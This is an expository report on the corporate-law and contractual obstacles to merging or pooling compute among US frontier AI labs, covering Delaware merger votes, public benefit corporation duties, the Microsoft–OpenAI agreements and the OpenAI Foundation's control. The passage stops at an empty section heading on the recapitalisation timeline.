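# Contracts and Corporate Control as Obstacles to Merging or Pooling US AI Labs

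## Ways to combine AI labs, and whose consent each needs

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They compete with one another, and their investors, founders and cloud suppliers hold rights under charters and contracts, many of which are private. Consolidation means bringing two or more labs under one owner, one management or one research programme. Compute pooling means letting one project use the computing capacity of several labs, with or without a merger.

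In early 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it might be better if building artificial general intelligence were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism. In June President Trump said the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A month later Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cited a Financial Times report that Altman was floating a 5% public stake in each leading AI company. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies and argues that nationalization begins with steps such as equity stakes, procurement dependence and compute allocation.

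None of those steps would merge any labs. A government that owns 5% of a company is one minority shareholder among many. This section explains who could block a single US AI project if the US government or the companies themselves wanted one.

### The labs and their owners

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company, OpenAI Group, are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company's conduct affects. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI Group's board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group in October 2025, when the company took its present form. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all that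 money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake would have shrunk to about 22%, but Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public* still puts it at roughly 26%.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* calculates the large holdings after Anthropic's initial public offering from the prospectus and the midpoint of the price range. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the votes. Meta also belongs in the list because it trains its own large models. Mark Zuckerberg holds super-voting shares there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

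| Lab | Main owners | Who holds control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, employees and other investors 47% (October 2025) | The Foundation, which appoints the directors |
| Anthropic | Amazon about 14.7%, Alphabet about 13.7%; the rest with founders, staff, funds and the public | A trust elects most directors; a company of the seven founders has 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
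| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Alphabet's board; its two founders hold high-vote shares |
| xAI | SpaceX | Elon Musk |
| Meta's AI division | Meta's public shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg |

Several investors back more than one lab. Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI's 2026 round and Nvidia $30 billion, according to Outlook Business. Amazon is also Anthropic's largest disclosed outside shareholder. Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans in late 2025 to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore be put to some of the same investors twice, once as owners of each lab, and they might gain as owners of one lab but lose as suppliers or owners of the other.

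### Four forms of consolidation

In a corporate merger, shareholders in one or both companies exchange their shares for cash or for shares in the combined company. The surviving company takes over everything else, including the model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), the employment contracts and the rented chips. A merger is the most complete way to combine labs and needs the most signatures, but researchers who dislike the new owner can still resign.

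A sale or licence of models and know-how transfers the weights, the code and the knowledge of how to train the next model, but not the company's shares. Microsoft already has a similar arrangement. *OpenAI restructures as public-benefit corporation and extends Microsoft partnership* (Chambers) reports that it keeps intellectual property rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. A licence can leave the original lab in business with its own copy. An outright sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets is, like a merger, for the board to recommend to stockholders under the Delaware Code. Much of the know-how is held by staff, so a buyer of weights will usually want to hire them too, and the seller cannot consent for them.

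Compute pooling combines only the labs' chip capacity, and rivals already do it by contract. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported deal under which Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Neither company's shareholders gave up any shares for it. Cloud companies are the more difficult party, because labs rent much of their capacity from them and can pool only what their leases allow them to pass on. Of the ways to combine labs, compute pooling is also the closest to what the Defense Production Act covers. That 1950 law lets the president allocate scarce goods and require companies to put government orders first.

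The loosest arrangement is a shared research programme between firms that stay separate. They share staff time and results, and perhaps access to some weights, but each company keeps its owners and its chips. The managements can agree to this without a merger vote. However, a lab that has licensed its technology or promised to keep a partner's information secret may need that partner's permission before it opens its files to a competitor. Antitrust law applies to this arrangement and to all the others.

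### Approving a merger in Delaware

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets the basic procedure for them. It does not cover every possible party, because Microsoft is incorporated in Washington (*Form 10-K*, 2026) and SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* requires each company's board to act first, by adopting a resolution that approves a written merger agreement and declares it advisable. The agreement sets out the terms, what holders will get for their shares, and any changes to the surviving company's charter. Under the statute, shareholders cannot bypass this step however many votes they have, so whoever appoints the directors has an early veto. Stockholders can also challenge the board's compliance in court. While Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard was pending,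 a stockholder sued over alleged breaches of the statutory rules on the board's role in the deal, and Chancellor McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery took up the case.

The stockholders vote next. Every stockholder, including holders of nonvoting stock, gets at least 20 days' notice. The merger needs a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote, not just a majority of the votes cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Once both companies' stockholders approve, the companies file the agreement, or a certificate in its place, with Delaware's Secretary of State, and the merger takes effect. The agreement may let either board withdraw at any time before then, even after its stockholders have approved the merger.

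The statute excuses some companies from the vote. A surviving company can skip it if its charter and existing shares stay the same and it issues new common stock equal to no more than 20% of what was outstanding. A very large buyer may therefore need approval only from the target's shareholders. If the target is listed or has more than 2,000 holders of record, the buyer can instead offer to buy all its voting stock. No vote is needed if the buyer ends up with enough shares to have carried one.

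Two willing companies with friendly shareholders could complete the statutory steps in about three weeks. Delays come from refusals, which are most likely in a separate class vote.

By default, all voting shares count together. A company's charter can also require a given class to approve in a separate vote, and in some cases the law requires this. For example, an invented lab, Larch, has 80 million common shares held by founders and staff and 20 million preferred shares held by investors, with one vote each. Its charter says that a merger also needs a majority of the preferred shares. When a rival offers to merge, 72 million common shares and 9 million preferred shares vote in favour, for a total of 81 million out of 100 million. The statute requires only 50 million and one, but the merger fails because the charter requires more than 10 million preferred votes.

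A single fund with 10 million of those preferred shares, a tenth of all the votes in Larch, could have stopped the deal by not voting. Its bargaining power comes entirely from the sentence in the charter, without which the founders could outvote it. Preferred shares usually convert into common stock when a company goes public, and vetoes of this kind usually end when they do, so the investors who can block a lab's deal can change on the day it lists.

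An outvoted shareholder may have appraisal rights, which allow them to ask a court to set the fair value of their shares and to be paid that amount in cash instead of accepting the merger terms. Appraisal makes a merger more expensive but does not stop it. Shareholders in big listed companies often lack these rights. The older text of the law reproduced in Shareholder Forum's *DGCL 262 Appraisal* excludes shares that trade on a national exchange or have more than 2,000 holders of record, with exceptions, chiefly for holders who must take cash in the merger.

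### What changes in a public benefit corporation

The voting steps are the same for a PBC. They used to differ, so older guides can mislead. Teaching material from the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2021) has an appendix on when a PBC needs a two-thirds vote under section 363. The current section, in Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, has no such rule. It only bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC. The OpenAI Foundation therefore could not merge into Anthropic, for example, but OpenAI Group could.

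The difference is in the directors' duty. When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 case, requires its board to seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. Until the summer of 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on how this balancing duty fits with Revlon.

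In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, decided on July 29, 2026, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook settled for now that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) do not have to seek the highest price when control changes hands. A private PBC had borrowed from two existing investors on terms that would raise their holding from about 25% to nearly 85% once they converted the debt into shares. Other stockholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the loan, mainly for not testing the market properly. The court dismissed the claims. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that the law requires PBC directors to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests, so a judge cannot review their decisions by a standard based on getting the highest price.

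According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026), the court applied a safe harbour under which a balancing decision satisfies a director's duties if the director was informed and had no personal interest in it, and if the decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This low bar protects a board whether it rejects a high offer because it distrusts the buyer's safety record or accepts a low one because it thinks a single joint project would be safer. PBC status is therefore a weak obstacle to a merger that the directors favour. The ruling is a limited precedent because it comes from a trial court, it concerned a financing, and the plaintiffs attacked only the financial side of the balance.

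Few people can sue over the balance. The public cannot, because under the statute directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit. Stockholders can if they hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less than 2%. OpenAI is private and worth $852 billion, so its stockholders would need about $17 billion worth of shares. At $74 a share, the middle of Anthropic's price range, $2 million is roughly 27,000 shares, which a wealthy individual could own. Winning damages would still be hard. Gibson Dunn points out that a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.

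### Contract terms that give others a say

Larch's class vote is a protective provision, a term that lets a class of investors veto specified acts, such as a merger or a new class of senior shares. Careful investors word it to also cover a sale or exclusive licence of the main assets, so that a company can't avoid the veto by selling its models instead of merging.

A change-of-control clause gives the other side rights, such as termination or repayment, when a company's owner changes. For example, a bank that lent Larch money for a data centre might be able to demand full repayment if a rival bought Larch. An anti-assignment clause forbids passing a contract to someone else without consent, so Larch could not hand its reserved chips to a joint project unless the cloud supplier agreed. If a buyer keeps the lab as a subsidiary, the lab remains the party to the contract, so an anti-assignment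 clause alone often does not apply. Suppliers that care who they are dealing with therefore ask for both clauses. Companies restrict transfers of their own shares in a similar way. Caproasia reports that in May 2026 Anthropic warned investors that sales of its stock without board approval were void.

A take-or-pay commitment is a promise to pay for capacity whether or not it is used. Anthropic has committed to buy $111 billion of cloud services from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report on its prospectus, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Such a commitment doesn't give the supplier a veto over a merger, but the merged labs would have to keep paying for all the capacity even if they needed less.

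### How far to trust the evidence

Securities filings are the best source on most of these points, since investors can sue a company that misstates something important in a prospectus. They also reveal other firms' contracts. The $1.25 billion-a-month deal between Anthropic and xAI surfaced in SpaceX's filing, as Augment observed, not in Anthropic's. But filings change while the regulator reviews them. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and finds that the first had no special founders' share, so anyone relying on that draft would have been wrong about how the company is controlled.

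Second-hand accounts of Anthropic's filing need more care than the filing itself, because they differ on important details. Legal 500 says the founders' 50.1% vote applies to everything put to stockholders, while Financial Express limits it to general shareholder matters. That difference could be decisive for a merger. The reported sums also vary. The Journal reports that Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud agreements, thezvi puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases. The writers probably counted different things.

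Court records reliably show what a judge decided but are less consistently reliable on the facts. When a case ends early, as *Drakes Landing* did, the opinion's account of events comes largely from the plaintiffs, and the judge accepts it for the sake of argument.

Company summaries tend to be accurate but incomplete. For example, OpenAI's page says that the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time. The *November Update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, adds that the Foundation's right to fire them is "non-exclusive", so someone else may have it too.

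Press reports are often the only public source for private contract terms. CNBC saw an OpenAI document for investors that listed dependence on Microsoft as a risk, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that such language was standard and years old, which more or less confirmed the report. A report that relies on unnamed sources and draws no reply deserves less weight. Published scenarios of a national AI project can show which consents their writers took for granted, but not that any particular clause exists.

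## Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI

Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019. It is now a large shareholder in OpenAI, its main cloud supplier and a licensee of its technology, and the two companies compete for customers. On April 27, 2026, they amended their agreement for the second time in six months.

The contract is private, but OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same five-point summary of the new terms, and most of what outsiders know comes from that summary. More may become public if OpenAI lists its shares, because companies that go public in the US normally have to file their most important contracts, though they can redact sensitive parts. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI's filing is confidential for now. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, Sam Altman has suggested that a listing before 2027 is unlikely.

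### The terms in force

Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032. The licence has been non-exclusive since April. According to PPC Land, this means OpenAI can grant comparable rights to other companies without breaching the agreement, which is the ordinary legal meaning of "non-exclusive".

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, remains OpenAI's "primary" cloud, and OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, though OpenAI may also sell all of them through any other cloud. Neither company has explained what "primary" means. It could require a minimum share of OpenAI's spending or have little practical effect. The first-release rule has an exception for cases where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what a product needs. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) paraphrases this as unable or unwilling, which would let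 OpenAI release a product elsewhere first whenever Azure lacked a feature it needed. Read literally, the exception applies only if Microsoft also declines to build the feature, so OpenAI might have to wait.

OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before but up to a total cap. The usual figure is 20%, but neither company has confirmed it, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch. The size of the cap is secret. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share.

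Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has shrunk from about 27% at the time of the October 2025 restructuring. Microsoft's annual report puts it at about 25% on June 30, 2026, and Infobae reports that the next quarterly filing put it at 24% at the end of September. Microsoft gave no reason for the latest fall, but a stake shrinks whenever a company issues new shares to others. At OpenAI's last valuation, 24% is worth roughly $200 billion. Microsoft has promised $13 billion in funding and had paid $11.9 billion of it by June.

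Microsoft also earns a lot from OpenAI as a supplier. In the year to June 2026, it booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share. In the next quarter, it booked $10 billion, about 11% of its sales and more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

### How the terms changed

In 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter describes as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. For the first six years of the partnership, under an unusual clause, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI reached AGI.

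That made it important who decided when AGI had arrived, and how. Willison (2026) traces the answers in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI alone still made the decision, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI early. If this clause were still in force, it would matter a great deal to a merger, because a government that wanted to combine the labs when AGI was close could expect Microsoft's rights to lapse at about the same time.

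In October 2025, OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft supported the change, and the companies signed a new agreement the same day. Under that agreement, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Until the panel verified one, Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure remained the only cloud for OpenAI's API, the interface other companies' software uses to send requests to its models. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided.

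Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning its confidential methods for developing models, would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. The companies did not count the model weights, the model architecture or the code for running and fine-tuning models as research, so Microsoft kept its rights to those for longer.

Each side also gained some freedom. OpenAI could develop products with third parties, although any resulting API products had to stay on Azure. Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before the panel had verified AGI, its models would face limits on computing power, but PPC Land reports that the limits were well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

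OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had required OpenAI to offer Microsoft new computing contracts before going to another supplier. Microsoft (2025) lists two further exceptions, which let OpenAI release some models with open weights and give US national security customers API access on any cloud.

These terms lasted six months. In February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced that Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, would be the exclusive third-party cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI said it would use 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and Amazon said it would invest $50 billion. The deal posed a problem because agents depend on models, and OpenAI had promised to offer API access to its models only on Azure. On the day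 of the announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly stated that nothing in it changed their October terms.

They seem to have disagreed in private. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report in The Information that Microsoft feared the AWS plan would breach the Azure contract, and that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, personally negotiated the April changes. Foley writes that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal but took no legal action. She sees the April changes as official permission for what OpenAI was already doing, since it had also been running services on Google's cloud.

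| Term | October 2025 | Since April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Microsoft's rights run through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive licence through 2032 |
| Confidential research methods | Microsoft's rights last until AGI or 2030, whichever is first | Not in the published summary |
| Sales through other clouds | Only products without an API, with an exception for national security | All products, after release on Azure |
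| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Reportedly 20% of its sales of OpenAI models on Azure | None |

The AGI clause is probably no longer in force. Most commentators, including Willison, conclude this because OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". But that phrase covers only the payments, and the companies have not said what happened to Microsoft's rights to research methods. Those rights may have ended, become part of the licence to 2032, or continued on the October terms, in which case the expert panel still has a role.

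### The licence after a merger

Microsoft's licence would almost certainly survive a merger, whether the buyer kept OpenAI as a subsidiary or absorbed it along with its obligations. Buying only the models might not end the licence either. Under US copyright law, a signed written licence of this kind normally survives a later sale of the copyright, but courts have not settled how far copyright protects model weights.

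The agreement could also contain a change-of-control clause in Microsoft's favour. According to Mint, the investor document that CNBC saw mentions the risk that Microsoft "modifies or terminates" the partnership. This suggests that Microsoft can leave the partnership in some circumstances, but it does not show whether a merger would be one of them.

A merger partner would worry more about its own technology. Microsoft's licence covers "OpenAI IP", a term the published summary does not define. Suppose that in January 2027 OpenAI merged with Larch, the invented lab whose preferred shareholders had a class vote, and that by the summer a joint team had trained a new model using OpenAI's code and Larch's data. If "OpenAI IP" means only what OpenAI itself owns, the merged company could put the new model in Larch's name, and Microsoft would have rights at most to the OpenAI code in it. If the term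 also covers OpenAI's affiliates, as it does in many commercial licences, Microsoft could use the new model until the end of 2032 and might even get Larch's older models without paying Larch anything.

Well-drafted licences often exclude technology that an acquirer owned before the deal. Such an exclusion would protect Larch's old models but not the joint one. Larch could keep its researchers and code away from OpenAI's, but then there would be little point in merging. A careful partner would therefore ask Microsoft for a written waiver before signing, and Microsoft could set the price. In 2025, a dispute over Microsoft's access to Windsurf's technology reportedly contributed to the failure of OpenAI's attempt to buy the coding company.

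### Giving the weights to a rival or a government project

OpenAI can license its models to a joint project much more easily now than it could in March 2026. While Microsoft's rights were exclusive, OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's consent to license the same models to a competitor. The October exception for national security customers would not have helped much, because it covered only API access. A customer with API access can send requests to a model but doesn't hold the weights, so it can't retrain the model or combine it with another lab's work.

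Microsoft's exclusivity ended in April, so OpenAI can now give another lab or a federal agency its own copy of the weights without breaching it. Some smaller problems remain. If giving the weights to a project counts as shipping a product, OpenAI may have to offer that product on Azure first, though a project that only does research would have a good argument that it isn't a product. OpenAI may also have to remove anything that belongs to Microsoft from what it hands over, since the two companies work together on chips and data centres and presumably promised to keep each other's secrets.

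The government could not easily bypass OpenAI by recruiting Microsoft instead. Microsoft already runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres, so it has physical access to the weights. However, US courts generally do not let the holder of a non-exclusive patent or copyright licence transfer it without the owner's consent. Microsoft sells access to the models, so it must have some right to serve them to customers. Whether it may also give a partner a copy depends on sublicensing terms that neither company has published.

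### Cloud and revenue terms

Compute pooling became easier in October 2025, when Microsoft lost its right of first refusal. OpenAI can now train on a shared pool of chips without first offering Microsoft the work. It would still owe Microsoft for the Azure services it promised to buy. If being OpenAI's "primary" cloud entitles Microsoft to a minimum share of its computing, moving most of its training to a pool could breach the agreement.

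The first-release rule could cause problems for a merger partner tied to another cloud provider. If the rule covered every product of the merged company, a lab that now launches its models on Amazon's or Google's cloud would have to launch them on Azure first. If it covered only products that OpenAI develops, the merged company could avoid it by releasing joint models through the other lab. A merger with Google DeepMind would also make Google part of the same company as OpenAI. Google could then argue that it was no longer a third party under Amazon's distribution deal and could sell Frontier on its own cloud, though Amazon would presumably disagree.

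The revenue share has the same problem of definition, but the stakes are lower. Suppose Larch has $10 billion in annual revenue when it merges with OpenAI. If the reported 20% share applied to the whole merged company, Larch's revenue would add $2 billion a year to the payments to Microsoft. But the payments are capped, so a wider definition would mostly make the merged company reach the cap sooner. The payments also stop after 2030. A buyer can estimate this cost and deduct it from the price, which is harder to do for Microsoft's right to use the buyer's own research.

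### Microsoft's vote

Microsoft cannot block a merger in the general stockholder vote without support from other investors. If every OpenAI share carries one vote and Microsoft votes its 24% against, a merger needs about two-thirds of the remaining votes. If the OpenAI Foundation votes its roughly 26% in favour, the merger still needs nearly half of the votes held by everyone else.

A separate class vote could give Microsoft a veto. Neither company has mentioned one, but two details in Microsoft's annual report suggest that its shares are not ordinary common stock. The report gives the 25% stake "on an as-converted basis", so at least part of the holding is probably in securities that convert into common stock. It also says that Microsoft's rights and priorities in a liquidation differ from its share of the ownership. Preferred shares often have both features, and often a class vote as well.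 Private companies' charters commonly treat a merger as a liquidation, so Microsoft's liquidation rights could affect how much it received in a merger.

The same report is good evidence that Microsoft does not control OpenAI. If it did, accounting rules would require Microsoft to consolidate OpenAI's results with its own. Microsoft instead uses the equity method, which is for investors with significant influence but not control. It could use this method and still hold a veto over mergers, because accountants treat such vetoes as protection for the investor rather than control.

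How Microsoft would vote on a merger probably depends on OpenAI's partner. Microsoft's Azure contracts with OpenAI made up 45% of its $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, according to Foley, or about $280 billion. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* reports that OpenAI accounts for most of Microsoft's AI revenue. A merger with Google DeepMind would put Microsoft's largest AI customer under the same owner as a rival cloud, so Microsoft would have strong reason to oppose it. Its vote on a merger with Anthropic is harder to predict. Microsoft owns part of Anthropic too, and that stake added $3.2 billion to its earnings in one quarter, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). Microsoft also supplies both labs with computing power, and a merged lab might need less of it.

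### How much of the obstacle is left

The April amendment largely removed the main contractual obstacle to combining OpenAI with another lab, if the purpose of a joint project is to stop the labs from duplicating each other's work or to put more chips behind a single training run. Before the amendment, Microsoft could have objected to almost any deal that gave OpenAI's models to someone else, and the two companies could have spent months arguing about whether AGI had arrived. Now OpenAI can license its models to anyone, sell them on any cloud and train them on other companies' chips.

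The case for a merger is much weaker if its purpose is control. People who want a single project often want it to decide how fast the technology advances and who can use it. Microsoft's licence would leave the same OpenAI models with a second company, which has the data centres to pursue AGI and has been free since October 2025 to do so on its own or with other partners. The end of the AGI clause makes this worse, because a project that reached AGI in 2028 would have been free of Microsoft's commercial rights at that point under the original terms, but would have to wait until 2033 under the current ones.

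The licence also becomes more valuable to Microsoft if "OpenAI IP" includes the work of a merged company. Whether it does is the most serious question in the agreement for a potential partner. A merger could go ahead without an answer, but the partner would risk having its research licensed to Microsoft under a definition it probably had not written. OpenAI can show the partner the contract during negotiations if the confidentiality terms allow, so the partner would know more than the public does.

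Microsoft's recent conduct suggests that it is willing to renegotiate. It gave up its exclusivity without going to court, through an amendment two months after the Amazon announcement. In return, it stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share and secured payments until 2030 that a declaration of AGI cannot end early. OpenAI might have to make similar concessions to get a waiver for a merger partner's technology. Buying back the whole licence would cost far more, because Microsoft has built its own products on OpenAI's models and would have to replace those models or keep paying for access.

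## Who controls OpenAI: the Foundation, the state attorneys general and the investors

The OpenAI Foundation has more power over a merger than Microsoft or any other investor. The Foundation is the original OpenAI, founded in 2015, and it now controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares. This arrangement dates from October 28, 2025, when OpenAI completed a recapitalisation (a reorganisation of its shares). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, agreed not to oppose the recapitalisation in return for commitments, several of which apply to mergers.

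The evidence on who controls OpenAI is better than the evidence on the Microsoft contract. OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, which sets out the rights of each class of shares, is a public filing. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites it article by article, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) quotes its main vetoes. The investors' agreements and the contract that defines the powers of the Foundation's safety committee are private.

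### What the Foundation owns and decides

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the recapitalisation closed. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) put it at close to $200 billion. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. According to OpenAI, the warrant grants shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares grows with the price. OpenAI Group was worth about $500 billion at the closing, so the threshold is a valuation of roughly $5 trillion in 2040. In a merger before then, the parties would probably have to agree on a value for the warrant.

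Fried and Reiter explain that the Foundation has a majority of the votes in director elections as long as it owns one share of Class N common stock. It could sell most of its 26% stake and still choose the whole board.

Holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the board in any 12-month period, but they cannot choose the replacements. Fried and Reiter think this power is weak, and the arithmetic supports their view. If the Foundation has 26% of the votes and Microsoft 24%, removing a director takes about 49% of all votes, and the remaining shareholders have 50%. Without Microsoft, they would have to be almost unanimous.

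OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors, or sign an agreement for a sale of material assets or a "Deemed Liquidation Event". In start-up charters, that term usually covers a merger that leaves the company's shareholders with less than half the votes in the combined company, and a sale or exclusive licence of substantially all the assets. If OpenAI's certificate uses the ordinary definition, the Foundation can veto a takeover of OpenAI Group but perhaps not its purchase of another company. The rule on new voting shares exempts Class B shares that OpenAI issues to make an acquisition, so the drafters seem to have expected OpenAI to buy other companies with stock.

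The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Under the California memorandum, the committee must also have an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. Giving model weights to another lab would ordinarily count as a security matter, so the committee could probably stop a transfer that was too small to count as a sale of material assets. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for model delays and met no resistance.

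The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group have mostly the same directors. In September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the Group's board, although OpenAI had promised to have a second such director by late October. This overlap makes a friendly merger easier, because most of the directors who approved it for the company would then vote on it again for the Foundation. In the second vote, they would have a different duty, to serve the charity's mission and the public.

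Critics doubt that the Foundation would ever refuse. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control is "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's directors did fire Sam Altman in November 2023, but they took him back within days after much of the staff threatened to leave, and most of those directors lost their seats. Employees have no formal vote on a merger, but they could probably block one by threatening to leave.

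Fried and Reiter know of only one earlier company where self-appointed guardians of a mission could overrule investors in a conflict this sharp. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with power over the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to end sales in Israel, against Unilever's wishes. Unilever then gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Unilever could get around the board because it controlled the assets. OpenAI's investors would find this harder, because the Foundation appoints the people who control OpenAI's assets.

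### The attorneys general's conditions

Both states insisted that the Foundation keep control and that OpenAI Group have the same mission as the charity, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They also required a rule, now in the certificate, that directors consider only this mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security issues. The certificate shields directors from liability for following the rule.

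This goes further than the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. If OpenAI's board could present a merger as a safety decision, shareholders who disliked the price would have very few grounds to sue. It is unclear whether the board could do this. The attorneys general count everything the safety committee decides as a safety and security issue, but *Not For Private Gain* notes that OpenAI has not said publicly how broadly it interprets the phrase.

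The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Not For Private Gain reports that Delaware gets the same notice for all of these except the move.

| Step | Foundation's written approval | 21 days' notice to both states |
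|---|---|---|
| Another company takes over OpenAI Group | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI buys a smaller lab with new Class B shares | Probably not | No, if the Foundation keeps control |
| OpenAI sells its models or other material assets | Yes | Only if control also changes |
| OpenAI licenses its models without exclusivity | Probably not | No |
| OpenAI shares computing power | Probably not | No |
| The Foundation loses its right to appoint directors | Yes | Yes |

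With the Foundation's approval, OpenAI could sell its model weights to a joint project without triggering the 21-day rule, as long as control of the company itself did not change. The attorneys general would still have their general powers over charities. Delaware also asked for advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), but a sale of weights might not count as one.

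The 21-day notice period is a minimum. California's memorandum requires a notice to contain all material facts, and an incomplete notice counts as never filed. The attorney general can ask for more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense. His office therefore has a lot of influence over when the 21 days begin.

The memorandum does not give California a veto. To stop a merger that the Foundation supported, either attorney general would probably have to persuade a court that the Foundation's directors were betraying its mission or giving away its assets. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has standing to sue because state law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity.

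Price would matter in such a case. When Jennings reviewed the recapitalisation, she hired the investment bank Moelis to help analyse it, and one of her aims was fair financial treatment for the nonprofit. If OpenAI's board accepted a low offer because it thought a joint project would be safer, the certificate might protect the directors from their shareholders, but the Foundation would still have to explain to two state attorneys general why a charity should give up billions of dollars.

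### How long the recapitalisation took

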